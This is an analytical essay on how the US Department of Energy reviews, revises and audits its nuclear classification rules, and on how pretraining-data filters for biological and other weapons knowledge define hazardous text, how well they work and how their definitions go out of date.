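If a revised guide still keeps a harmless fact secret, the Department of Energy (DOE) can release it a year later, and historians and engineers will have lost only a year's access to it. If the guide releases a dangerous fact, people may copy it before DOE notices the mistake. DOE's 1992 study called publication "essentially irreversible" because officials can no longer control information once the public can get it.

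The study made an exception for information that DOE had declassified but not yet made public. In practice, officials can still keep such information from an adversary, though they may not have the legal power to do so.

### The power to reclassify

Under the presidential order in force in 1992, Cabinet-level officials could reclassify National Security Information if doing so would still prevent damage. DOE had no such power over Restricted Data. Its General Counsel had traditionally held that once DOE declassified an area, everything in it stayed unclassified unless the original decision had allowed for exceptions. The decisions to declassify civil power reactors and the reprocessing of their spent fuel allowed for none. If someone discovered a much cheaper way to extract plutonium from spent fuel, DOE could not classify it, even if it would help a country seeking nuclear weapons.

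The reviewers asked Congress to let the Secretary classify specific topics in areas that DOE had already opened, if technology or national security conditions changed. In the final report, the Department of Energy called this power "essential to address timidity in the declassification process". An official who can never reverse a release has a strong incentive to refuse it over a small doubt. With the power to reclassify, the same official might open a whole field and classify a dangerous discovery later if one appeared.

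This argument is strongest for unpublished discoveries and much weaker for facts already in print, because readers keep their copies. The 1992 study recommended a limited power to reclassify but warned that DOE might use it on information that had already spread widely. An official who released something doubtful, believing DOE could recall it, would be taking a bigger risk than he realised. DOE could gain some of the benefit without a new law by writing an exception for major new developments into each broad declassification.

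The change Congress made in 2013 applies only to Formerly Restricted Data, which was never declassified. DOE can still label some declassified weapons information as Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI).

Only DOE can declassify Restricted Data. If another agency opens a file that contains some, the release is unauthorised, the information is still legally secret, and the government can take the file back. This is legally different from reclassifying a document that was properly declassified, though a researcher who has already read the file may see little difference. The National Security Archive describes such withdrawals as effectively reclassifying records that were already open.

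### Congress and the declassified files

Unauthorised releases of this kind became a political issue in the late 1990s. President Clinton's Executive Order 12958 of April 1995 had introduced automatic declassification after 25 years, even for records that nobody had reviewed. Agencies had accumulated over a billion pages that old. The order exempted nuclear secrets, but an old Army or State Department file might contain one on a single page, with no indication on the cover.

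*Openness and Secrecy at the Department of Energy* (Aftergood, 2000) quotes officials on both sides of the dispute that followed. Senators Jon Kyl, Richard Shelby and Bob Smith warned the White House in 1998 that agencies had already released some nuclear secrets and might soon release many more. Kenneth Baker, a DOE official, agreed that the problem posed "a great national security risk". The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, had earlier pointed out that agencies had declassified over 300 million pages in 25 years, mostly without reading each one, and that no evidence of harm had emerged. John Carlin, the head of the National Archives, thought checking every document would be too expensive to be feasible.

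Congress acted on the senators' warning in Public Law 105-261, which took effect on 17 October 1998. The law required agencies to check old records page by page for nuclear secrets before declassifying them, unless the records were "highly unlikely" to contain any. To carry this out, DOE and the National Archives wrote the Special Historical Records Review Plan, which took effect in January 1999 and provided for training other agencies' reviewers and checking their work.

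The first law did not cover files that agencies had already declassified. In 1999, after allegations that China had stolen secrets from the weapons laboratories, Congress extended the requirement to those files in Public Law 106-65. Under the revised plan, records already open to the public stayed open while DOE checked them, and DOE withdrew only those in which it found nuclear secrets. Records that the Archives was still processing had to pass a check before the public could see them.

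Government Executive's *Agencies' efforts to declassify documents stalled* (1999) judged that the new law effectively dismantled a programme that had opened nearly 600 million pages in four years. Congress provided no money for the second review, according to *Congress Moves to Cripple Declassification* (1999) in Aftergood's newsletter, Secrecy & Government Bulletin. By October 1999, DOE had assigned 44 reviewers to that review, and its acting director of classification wanted 20 more.

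The page-by-page rule is still in force, though Congress moved it elsewhere in the statutes in December 2025. The U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data* requires DOE to report every two years on any mistaken releases it finds. A companion provision, the U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025), requires DOE to check its own documents for Restricted Data before releasing them.

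### What the audits found

DOE's first report to Congress covered mistakes known from before the 1998 law. The department had audited about 948,000 pages and found documents containing nuclear secrets, totaling about 14,890 pages (Department of Energy, 1999). That total includes pages without secrets in those documents, so it cannot be used to calculate the share of audited pages that contained secrets.

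The Department of Energy's *Second Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999) describes the first large audit. Reviewers examined about 52 million pages of public records at the National Archives and found 25 documents with nuclear secrets. About 40 of the documents' roughly 560 pages were classified, or about 0.8 per million pages examined. A senior official had told Aftergood that about one page per million should not have been there.

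The true rate was probably higher, because the reviewers must have sampled or skimmed much of the material. If all 44 had spent 230 working days on the audit, each would have had to examine more than 5,000 pages a day.

Later audits found more mistaken releases. The figures below come from that report and from the Department of Energy's third (2001), twelfth and twenty-fifth (2007) reports on inadvertent releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data.

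| Report | Pages examined | Documents with nuclear secrets | Classified pages | Classified pages per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 52 million | 25 | about 40 | 0.8 |
| Third | 100 million | 288 | 840 | 8.4 |
| Twelfth | 1.28 million | 489 | 574 | 448 |
| Twenty-fifth | 4.03 million | 515 | 1,193 | 296 |

These figures do not mean that agencies were becoming more careless, because all the documents in the 2007 report dated from 1950 to 1966, and by 2001 DOE and the Archives were trying to identify the public collections most likely to contain nuclear secrets. Rates still varied widely: early in 2006 reviewers found nine classified pages in over 2.5 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply*, but a report that August listed 736 in about 465,000.

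According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*, DOE had by then spent nearly $22 million checking 204 million pages, or about 11 cents a page. At that rate, finding each classified page would have cost about $140,000 in the 52 million pages of the second report and about $70 in the August 2006 batch. Reading a risky collection closely no doubt costs more than the average, but the gap is so large that choosing the right boxes must matter far more than checking all of them.

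The mistaken releases in these reports happened when other agencies and the Archives declassified old files in bulk; DOE staff made none of them. In the first report, some of the released records carried the correct nuclear markings, while others were marked only as National Security Information. In the third report, 225 of the 288 documents had faulty markings, some dating from when the documents were written, so a reviewer who relied on them could easily have missed the classified information.

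Better training seems to have reduced mistaken releases. In October 2004 the Department of Energy reported three improperly declassified documents in 1.66 million pages of newly processed records, compared with 315 in 1.36 million pages that agencies had released earlier. DOE credited the courses it gave to other agencies' reviewers, but part of the difference may be because DOE chose riskier collections among the older releases.

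### The attack on the Openness Initiative

Critics in Congress and the press said O'Leary's programme endangered nuclear secrets. The Washington Times columnist Frank Gaffney had compared her first announcement, on 7 December 1993, to the attack on Pearl Harbor. When Senate Majority Leader Trent Lott proposed the 1999 amendment, he said the government needed to find out whether her initiative had released nuclear secrets and to ensure that declassification did not help Iran or North Korea build weapons. Representative Dana Rohrabacher called her releases "worse than the Rosenbergs", the couple executed in 1953 for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

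Representative Curt Weldon accused O'Leary or the administration at least four times of leaking the design of a modern warhead to U.S. News & World Report. One of these accusations appears in the Congressional Record's *Information Relative to the Cox Report* (1999), a speech about a congressional inquiry into Chinese espionage. Aftergood replied that the magazine had printed an artist's impression based on public sources. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had supplied the information, and the magazine had credited it.

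Kyl told the Associated Press that a 140-page government study described many mistaken releases of weapon design information. Secrecy & Government Bulletin identified the study as DOE's published list of declassification decisions, which covers only topics that DOE had released properly. DOE sent Congress its first report on actual mistakes in late November 1999, nearly two months after Clinton signed the second law.

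The New York Times made the subtler criticism that the government had "gambled" on disclosure to help end the arms race. O'Leary had hoped that Russia would publish a list of its nuclear tests after she published the American one, and it did. Aftergood answered that experts had supported releasing the American list whatever Russia did. He also noted that the Review had marked more topics for stronger protection than for release.

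A. Bryan Siebert, who directed DOE's classification office, told a meeting at Harvard's Belfer Center that openness had never meant indiscriminate declassification. The audits support him with respect to DOE's own staff. Lott's amendment dealt with files that agencies had opened under the 1995 order, not with the topics that O'Leary had declassified.

The critics were right that nuclear secrets had reached public shelves. The design information in the third report concerned weapons from the 1940s and 1950s, but Iraq's enrichment programme had shown that technology of that age could still be useful. Three of the documents in that report appeared on the internet. Aftergood concluded from the first report that the releases had apparently not affected the spread of weapons. DOE had found compelling evidence in only one case that a researcher had used the information, which concerned weapons deployed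 in a foreign country in the early 1950s. But DOE might not have known if a foreign agent had photocopied a file, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the releases were safe.

### Wrong rules and wrongly applied rules

Suppose a guide classifies the combination of a storeroom's padlock but not the padlock's brand. If a clerk releases a memo containing the combination, the clerk has misapplied a sound rule, and the plant can change the combination and retrain the clerk. If the clerk instead releases the brand, as the guide allows, and it turns out that anyone can open that brand with a hairpin, the rule itself was wrong, and retraining clerks to follow it would not stop them from releasing the brand again.

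In its page audits, DOE counted a document as a mistaken release if it contained information that was secret under the current guides. If the Review had wrongly released a topic, documents about that topic would have passed the audit. The results therefore cannot show that the Review's decisions were safe or that they caused the mistaken releases.

When reviewers judge documents by the guides, releasing a needless secret also counts as a mistake. Of the 840 classified pages in the third report, 760 were Formerly Restricted Data and 80 were Restricted Data. William Burr of the National Security Archive thought it understandable that DOE would retrieve weapon designs, but he wanted better guidelines so that reviewers would not impound documents of little or no sensitivity. In 2006 he found officials blacking out Cold War missile totals that the United States had once given to the Soviet Union,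 according to the History News Network's *Cold War Missiles Target of Blackout*. Bryan Wilkes, a spokesman for DOE's nuclear weapons agency, defended the withdrawals in the History News Network's *NCH Washington Update* (2006), arguing that classified weapons data had been in the open and that the government had to take it back because of concern about rogue nations and terrorists.

An audit could also test the rules themselves if two people reviewed each document in a sample. One would check whether the release followed the guide. The other, an expert who had not seen the first reviewer's answer, would judge whether the information could do real harm.

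| | Expert finds a real danger | Expert finds no real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Release broke the guide | Rule wrongly applied: withdraw the document and find out why the reviewer missed it | Rule may be too strict: consider releasing the topic |
| Release followed the guide | Rule may be too lax: consider changing the guide | No mistake |

When a release violates the classification guide, the auditor still has to find out why. DOE's separate inspections of other agencies helped identify causes. According to the Department of Energy, inspectors checked whether reviewers had current guidance and interviewed them about their duties. In 2000 they visited five agencies or military offices and found, among other problems, that reviewers needed training to recognise nuclear secrets. Reviewers with outdated guides need new copies, and those who cannot recognise nuclear secrets need training. If well-trained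 reviewers at several agencies all make the same mistake with the current guide, its wording is probably unclear.

The sample should also include documents that agencies have withheld. DOE's audits covered only records that agencies had declassified, so they could not show how much harmless material was still being withheld. The review that Congress ordered in the 1990s delayed some documents for 20 years before the National Security Archive received them in full.

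## Rules for regular review since 1997

The working group that proposed the Review in 1992 expected that more reviews would be needed. In its study, the Department of Energy suggested holding major reviews at reasonable intervals, such as every six years, or when a major policy change required one. Using both conditions makes sense. If reviews happened only at fixed intervals, guides written for the Cold War could stay in use for years after it ended. Busy officials could also avoid reviews that depended only on a major policy change by always deciding that no change had been major enough.

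DOE's current regulations require the department to check its guides every five years and let people question individual decisions in between, but they do not require another exercise on the scale of the Review.

### The 1997 regulation

On 31 December 1997 DOE published Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which applies to every agency that holds nuclear secrets. The regulation partly answered the National Research Council's complaint about hidden rules, because the public could now read the tests that officials had to apply, although the guides stayed closed.

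The Department of Energy listed 14 subjects that officials should presume to be unclassified and six that they should presume to be secret. The open subjects include basic science, civilian power reactors and the types of waste that weapons plants produce. The secret ones include detailed weapon designs, even for retired weapons, and features of naval reactors that civilian reactors do not need.

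The open subjects include several of the Review's proposals, such as DOE's total stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium, provided that the totals do not reveal the size of the weapons stockpile. Officials should also presume that the date, place and approximate yield of past American nuclear tests are open. This partly meets a request from the Council, which had asked DOE to reconsider the classification of the yields themselves.

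Anyone who wants an exception to a presumption has to argue for it. For example, an official who wants to keep a plant's types of waste secret has to explain why that plant differs from the others. The design of a retired weapon is presumed classified, so someone who wants to publish it has to justify its release.

The official then applies six criteria:

1. whether the information is so widely known that classifying it would make the system less credible
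2. whether publishing it would help someone counter or endanger an American weapon
3. whether it would significantly help an adversary gain or improve a nuclear capability
4. whether publication would harm foreign relations
5. whether publication would benefit the public, including through education, public discussion and economic growth
6. whether publication would make a government programme cheaper or more acceptable to the public

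The last two criteria required officials to consider the benefits of release, which the Review's main rule had left out. They explicitly included public discussion, as the Council had wanted. DOE also told officials to keep nuclear information secret only if they could identify and describe an undue risk. If there was significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they had to declassify the information.

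Outsiders gained several ways to influence the system. Anyone could send DOE a suggestion or complaint, and the department would try to answer within 60 days. They could also propose information for declassification. DOE's director of declassification had to meet periodically with interested members of the public, and the department had to produce an annual report.

The regulation also required DOE to maintain the Openness Advisory Panel permanently. The panel gave the Secretary independent advice on openness, including classification issues that affected the public. It was already at work by August 1997, when it advised DOE on revising its guides.

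### What DOE changed in 2018

The panel lasted less than nine years after that. It was a subcommittee of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, which the Secretary abolished in May 2006. DOE set up the board again in 2010 but not the panel. The regulation continued to require the panel for more than 12 years after it ended.

In December 2018 the Department of Energy issued a revised regulation, which took effect the next month. The department said changes in law and policy since 1997 had made parts of the old text outdated. It removed the panel from the regulation and said it was providing more information about declassification proposals and formal challenges, to encourage people to tell it which records interested them.

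Proposals and challenges are useful for asking DOE to reconsider particular items, but the panel could advise on policy as a whole, for example by warning that field offices had no money to carry out reviews.

DOE dropped the annual report in the same revision, on the grounds that it had received only one request for it since 1997. This is weak evidence that nobody used the report, since people who found a copy online had no reason to request one. A Freedom of Information Act request is a poor substitute because the requester has to know what to ask for. Anyone who read the annual report for 2000 could learn, without knowing to ask, that 18 approved changes had not yet been made in the guides.

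The revised text also makes smaller changes to the 1997 version. The director no longer has to meet members of the public, and DOE no longer requires a separate justification when it departs from a presumption. DOE reasoned that the director would justify the exception anyway while applying the criteria. A later reviewer may have more trouble finding that reason if it is part of a longer analysis.

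A change to the rule on doubt may matter more for old secrets. The 1997 text required officials to declassify information if there was significant doubt about the need for secrecy. The current text only bars the director from classifying new information in that situation. It no longer states a duty to declassify, although regular reviews deal mainly with existing topics. Someone could argue that the duty survives, because officials use the same section when they review those topics.

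DOE also added a seventh criterion: whether the information would help terrorists develop a nuclear weapon, produce nuclear materials or use such materials in an attack. Terrorism is a good reason for secrecy, and the Review's principles covered it. However, the new criterion lacks the word "significantly", which limits the criterion on other adversaries, so an official could count even slight help to terrorists as a reason for secrecy.

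### The present interval and what can happen sooner

DOE must now review all its guides on nuclear information at least once every five years and declassify any information that no longer meets the standards. An earlier version of the rule, *Classification guides* in the Code of Federal Regulations, already required the people who wrote nuclear guides to review them at least that often.

If foreign scientists publish a classified fact a month after DOE has reviewed the relevant guide, DOE might not reconsider the topic for almost five years. Other agencies are required to check their own nuclear guides against DOE's only once every five years, so an agency that had just done so could take almost five more years to notice DOE's change. The fact might then stay secret in that agency's guide for nearly ten years after its publication.

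DOE can act sooner if a topic comes to its attention. The current rules in the Code of Federal Regulations provide several ways for this to happen.

| What happens | Who starts it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review of DOE's guides | DOE | At least every five years |
| Proposal to declassify information | Anyone | None stated |
| Formal challenge to a classification | Anyone with authorised access to the information | First response within 60 days; the person may appeal if there is none after 180 days |
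| Request for a decision where no guide topic applies | A classifier, through the agency's nuclear classification manager | 90 days |
| Appeal against DOE's refusal to release nuclear information in a document | The person who requested the document | None stated for considering declassification |
| Unauthorised disclosure from an authoritative or credible source | DOE | None stated |

People with authorised access can insist on an answer to a challenge, but DOE has no deadline for answering a proposal from an outsider, such as a historian. The outsider could ask DOE about the proposal, and the department says it will make every effort to answer questions within 60 days, but it might reply only that it is still considering the proposal.

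Appeals are a particularly useful way to find outdated topics. The official who handles an appeal applies the current guide, so the requester may lose even if the rule is obsolete. But DOE must also consider whether the withheld information is a candidate for declassification and, if so, start a proposal. The requester does not need to know about the topic or how DOE changes its guides.

The current rules also let DOE classify new information in a subject it has already declassified, unless that information is already widespread in published work. This resembles part of the power the reviewers asked Congress for.

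In 2026, DOE considered a stricter way to force reviews. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), which followed a presidential order on energy regulations, would have made Part 1045 expire on 13 July 2031 unless the Secretary extended it. DOE argued that "simply promising to review rules is insufficient" because the promise gives an agency too little incentive to do the reviews.

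Some commenters objected that regulations might expire even if DOE never held the public consultations it had promised. DOE withdrew the direct final rule on 9 July 2026, four days before it was due to take effect, but an identical proposal was still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

DOE had a point about incentives, but Part 1045 was the wrong thing to put an expiry date on. If it expired, the Atomic Energy Act would still keep nuclear information secret, while the presumptions of openness and the duty to review guides would disappear. An expiry date on each secret topic would put more pressure on the people who want to keep it secret. Automatically releasing weapons information on that date would be too dangerous, since an overworked office might miss the deadline. A missed deadline could instead send the topic to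 a more senior official.

### The government-wide guidance review

The Review also became a model for other agencies. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in December 2009, requires agencies that create National Security Information to review their classification guides at least every five years. Aftergood had recommended wider use of DOE's approach in a 2009 paper. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), he reports that William Leary of the National Security Council helped get the requirement into the order.

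The guidance review does not cover Restricted Data, the main subject of DOE's Fundamental Classification Policy Review. In the 2022 round, the Department of Energy (2022) found National Security Information in 88 of its 128 guides and evaluated the 3,374 topics that contained it. The department reviews its nuclear topics separately under Part 1045.

Agencies have completed three rounds, in 2012, 2017 and 2022. Most of the published figures count guides.

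| Round | Agency | Guides at the start | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 25 agencies together | 3,103 | 869 cancelled or consolidated (28%) |
| 2017 | Navy | 936 | 421 left (55% fewer) |
| 2017 | Army | 486 | 77 eliminated (16%) |
| 2017 | DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency | 189 | 29 cancelled (15%) |
| 2022 | Department of Defense, including the armed services | 2,139 | 1,810 left (15% fewer) |

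DOE cancelled guides in the 2012 round. The National Coalition for History reports that DOE also reduced the number of subjects exempt from automatic declassification and replaced unpredictable events with fixed dates for ending secrecy. Fixed dates are easier to apply because a classifier may never hear that an event has taken place. DOE's part of the round took more than two years (Department of Energy, 2012).

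Before agencies submitted their final reports in 2012, John Fitzpatrick, the head of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), asked them how much information was no longer classified as a result of their reviews. He also asked them to estimate how much future information would escape classification (Aftergood 2012, *Agencies Told to Report on Decline in Secrecy*). Most agencies did not answer the first question (Aftergood 2012, *Fundamental Review Leads to Some Reductions in Secrecy*), but the Department of Homeland Security identified 157 subtopics that no longer needed to be secret.

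The 2017 round reduced some restrictions as well as the number of guides. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence cut its decisions barring the release of information to foreigners from 95 to 15. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to go from 147 officials who could create new secrets to 21. The Central Intelligence Agency decided that its guide needed more detail, which may help classifiers protect a specific fact without classifying everything around it.

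The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2022) gives unusually full figures. The department cancelled 283 guides and consolidated or replaced 92, but it shortened the period of secrecy in only one case, lengthened it in three, and removed no exemptions from automatic declassification. The Department of State (2022) neither added nor deleted any major category of classified information.

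The duty to hold these reviews appears to still be in force. The July 2026 version of DOE's regulation cites Executive Order 13526 as part of its legal authority. ISOO (2022) notes that a separate government-wide regulation also sets the five-year limit. The next round is therefore due in 2027.

Some agencies update their guidance more often than every five years. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, merged all its guidance into a single guide in 2017 and reissues it about every six months. Staff can propose changes through an online tool, and the agency publishes each decision as soon as an official approves it. The guide also explains why each secret is valuable, what damage its release could do and, if possible, how staff can discuss the subject without revealing the secret. The next reviewer can start by checking whether these explanations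 are still true.

Frequent revision may not be enough for a field that changes quickly. The Pentagon's artificial intelligence office considered writing one AI guide for the whole department but concluded that keeping it current would take too much work. It instead recommended department-wide principles, with detailed guidance for each programme. General principles should need less revision, but those writing the detailed guides may interpret the principles differently.

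### Housekeeping and real change

Aftergood supports these reviews because they can turn an agency's own staff into reformers. He argued in a 2017 article for FAS that agencies have reasons to reduce secrecy, which costs money, gets in the way of sharing information and may conflict with orders from senior officials. But he found that agencies had mostly cancelled guides because a programme had ended or a technology had gone out of use, not because they had declassified the subject.

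Cancelling a guide has some value because nobody can then use it to classify a new document, but another guide may cover the same information. During the first round, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, retired guides on three subjects. FAS reports that the commission could still rely on other authorities, including joint guides with DOE, if information on those subjects needed protection.

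The number of guides an agency eliminates does not measure how much information it declassifies. If ten guides all classify the same fact, an agency that merges them into one can report a 90 per cent reduction while the fact stays secret. If it keeps all ten guides but declassifies the fact in each, it reports no reduction.

In 2022, the National Security Agency was planning a much larger merger, which would replace 150 guides, containing 3,500 classification decisions, with four. This would help staff by giving them fewer places to look and making them less likely to find contradictory rules, but cutting the number of guides by 97 per cent would not necessarily declassify any information.

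Counts of new secrets are a little more informative. From 2014 to 2016, agencies reported the lowest numbers on record of original classification decisions, which classify information for the first time rather than by applying an existing guide. A retired intelligence official told Aftergood that the figures were hopelessly inaccurate. Aftergood replied that a sharp fall could still mean something if the errors were roughly constant from year to year.

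Agencies may have reported fewer original classification decisions because they changed how they counted once they knew that senior officials wanted fewer secrets. An agency can also report fewer because its guides already cover more subjects. Declassifying old secrets is a large part of what a guidance review is for, but the figures do not show how many have been declassified.

The lack of outside reviewers may help explain the modest results. In its 2010 directive for the first round, ISOO called for the "broadest possible range of perspectives", but most agencies consulted nobody outside their own organisation, and Aftergood knew of none that had invited public comment. For the second round, ISOO told agencies that the official who had originally classified the information should not conduct the review alone, but it did not provide for public comment. In 2022 the Department of Defense's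 working groups included technical experts and people who used the guides.

Aftergood supports involving outsiders by noting that the interagency appeals panel regularly overturns agencies' decisions. People probably appeal the decisions that look weakest, so the panel's record cannot show what share of all secrets is unnecessary. But it does show that officials from other agencies can find mistakes the original agency missed, without giving the public access to secrets. The panel cannot hear appeals over Restricted Data. DOE makes the final decision on those, so an outside check during its regular reviews would be especially useful.

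A lack of outsiders is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Review also relied almost entirely on insiders and still recommended substantial releases. Its working groups had to consider whether individual topics should stay secret, had decades of neglected topics to examine, and worked for a Secretary who wanted results. An agency that reviewed its guides properly in 2017 might find little to release in 2022, so making few changes does not prove that its staff did a poor job.

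To show the results of a review, an agency should report how many topics it declassified, downgraded, upgraded or gave an earlier release date. It should also describe the most important changes if it can do so safely, since one broad topic may matter more than 50 narrow ones. The report should include upgrades because a single reform can both lower and raise classification levels. For example, intelligence agencies told the Director of National Intelligence that they could probably abolish the Confidential level, but some of the information would then become unclassified and some would move up to Secret.

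Agencies could also test how the new guides affect documents. One classifier would mark 200 recent documents using the old guides, and another would mark the same documents using the new ones. If the results were identical, the agency would have revised its guides without changing what they protect. If 30 documents became unclassified, it would have an answer to Fitzpatrick's question. Because two people can interpret the same guide differently, both classifiers should also mark some documents using the same guide to measure how often they disagree.

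## How training-data filters define hazardous content and how the definition ages

A developer applies its definition of hazardous text before training a model, and that definition affects the model for as long as anyone uses it. When DOE corrects a classification guide, classifiers can apply the new version to the next document they read. A developer that corrects its filter specification has to train a new model, or train the old one further, before the correction has any effect. Copies of the old model that people have already downloaded do not change.

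*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of such a filter. The researchers, from the open-model group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, removed biology text related to biological weapons and then tested what the resulting models could still do.

### From a written definition to a trained model

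Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot advise anyone on keeping bees. The developer must first define what counts as beekeeping. Instructions for opening a hive clearly count, and a recipe for honey cake probably does not, but an article on bee diseases is a doubtful case. Hazardous biology has many more doubtful cases, because vaccine researchers and weapon makers need some of the same facts.

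O'Brien and colleagues counted content as hazardous if it was roughly similar to the material behind WMDP-Bio, an existing multiple-choice test on six topics that are close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. They acknowledged that a real product would need precise boundaries and that they had not tried to draw any.

The next step is to collect labelled examples. The test's makers had assembled 24,453 scientific papers containing the unwanted knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology. This choice probably did more to set the boundary than any written definition could, because every later step copied it. But the examples were nearly all scientific papers, while the training data came from the whole web. To narrow the gap, the researchers had one language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They had another model label about 75,000 web documents, so part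 of the definition now depended on a language model's judgement.

The researchers then made a word list from 15,231 of the hazardous papers. A language model extracted specialist terms and checked whether each was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40 per cent of its appearances in the labelled biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, including "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses", and the filter set aside any document that contained two or more of them. In tests this caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but only about half of the documents it caught were hazardous, because harmless documents can also contain these terms.

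A trained classifier can correct some of these mistakes because it reads the words in context. The researchers trained theirs on 198,184 labelled documents. It gave each document that the word list had set aside a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers had to choose the score above which the filter would delete a document.

The classifier's threshold was set at 0.0105, which removed about 5 per cent of the documents from the last stage of training. The same classifier removed about 2 per cent at a threshold of 0.5. The lower threshold more than doubled the amount of text that counted as hazardous, although the definition and the examples stayed the same. A specification that recorded only the written definition would omit the choice of threshold and most of the other decisions.

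The filter deleted whole documents. In one version, the researchers replaced them with documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the training data would still contain a similar amount of science. Then they trained each model from scratch.

### What the filter removed

The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and each trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The strictest version of the filter used only the word list to select documents for deletion. It removed 8.4 per cent of documents (about 34.5 million) from the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent from the last stage.

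O'Brien and colleagues asked the WMDP-Bio questions in two ways. In the first, the model saw all four possible answers, but the researchers left out questions that other models could answer without reading the question. In the second, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score 25 per cent on either version.

| Filter | Hazard questions, answers shown | Hazard questions, answers rated separately | Average on general tests |
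|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering reduced the second score to about the level of guessing. The first score stayed higher, perhaps because a model can learn general tricks for choosing among answers. General knowledge hardly changed. The researchers measured the effect on harmless biology with high-school and college questions, but they left out virology and medical genomics, which overlapped with the target. A loss was most likely in those subjects, so the results do not show how useful the filtered models would be to a medical student.

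The filter also deleted text that had nothing to do with weapons. The researchers' published examples include an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short, a news report on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. All three had gone through both the word list and the classifier. The researchers thought such mistakes were probably common but did not measure the rate in the real training data because labelling enough documents would have been too much work.

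The main benefit of filtering was that it made the knowledge harder to put back. The researchers trained the finished models further on about 300 million tokens of the relevant papers, as someone might do after downloading an open model. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. But a filtered model could still answer a question if the user supplied a passage containing the answer, and a model that can search the web might find that passage itself.

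Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried a similar approach at the AI company Anthropic, with the broader target of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reported a 33 per cent reduction in accuracy, relative to guessing, on a test of harmful capabilities. The raw score fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. If guessing gives 25 per cent, the model's lead over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The model started with little of the knowledge that the test measures, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how filtering would work on a stronger model.

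### Filtering words instead of documents

Deleting a whole document because of one hazardous paragraph also discards the harmless text around it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology.

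One team based its definition of medicine mostly on topics in three sets of exam questions. The definition included symptoms, treatments, virology and neurology, but excluded psychiatry, epidemiology, pregnancy and cosmetic surgery. Under these rules, a filter should remove an explanation of how a virus damages the lungs but keep an account of how the same virus spread through a city. Another team could reasonably have chosen different topics.

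Labelling single tokens by hand would have taken far too long, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features, each with a short description. They used another language model to pick out the medical features from these descriptions, which left about 600. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. They then trained a small classifier that takes little compute to run on 8.2 million labelled tokens and used it to filter the full training data.

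They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to match the largest token-filtered model on medical text. It needed about one-thirtieth to match a model trained with whole documents deleted. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their performance dropped slightly in biology but not in other subjects. Only about half the tokens in the documents that a document filter would have deleted were medical, which explains much of why token filtering did so little damage outside medicine.

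The researchers also found that filtering was about ten times less effective when they started it 40 per cent of the way through training. A developer that adds a category partway through training will therefore have missed much of the benefit of filtering it.

A filter that removes too much is easier to correct than one that removes too little. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could fairly efficiently train a finished model on the dual-use text that the filter had removed. DOE faced the same imbalance when it decided what to release.

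### Why a definition ages

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how quickly a filter goes out of date. A simple test would be to build a filter from one year's papers and run it on text from later years. Without such a test, nobody knows whether a specification stays adequate for six months or five years, though the way filters work suggests several causes of ageing.

New science first causes problems at the word list. Suppose beekeepers adopt a new kind of hive and invent names for its parts. A manual that uses the new names may contain fewer than two listed terms, so the filter keeps it without passing it to the classifier, and improving the classifier would not help. In the main stage of the *Deep Ignorance* training, the word list let through more than 90 per cent of documents with no further check.

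Words can also acquire new uses. Before 2020, a web page that mentioned coronaviruses was probably about human or animal medicine, but during the pandemic it might be about basketball. The deleted tournament article could be an example, although the difference between scientific papers and ordinary web pages might explain the mistake equally well.

A classifier trained on old labels repeats the judgements behind them. Rathi and Radford simulated labelling errors by switching some labels at random, and found that even a small increase in errors made an accurate filter much less effective. Outdated labels may be worse, because their errors are concentrated in one subject. If one document in a thousand describes a new technique and the classifier misses every one, its error rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, but every document on the technique stays in the training data.

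To save money, developers may have the old classifier label examples for the new one. In Rathi and Radford's tests, token classifiers trained on a weaker classifier's labels outperformed it, but document classifiers did worse than it. Neither kind could learn about a subject that the weaker classifier had not been trained on.

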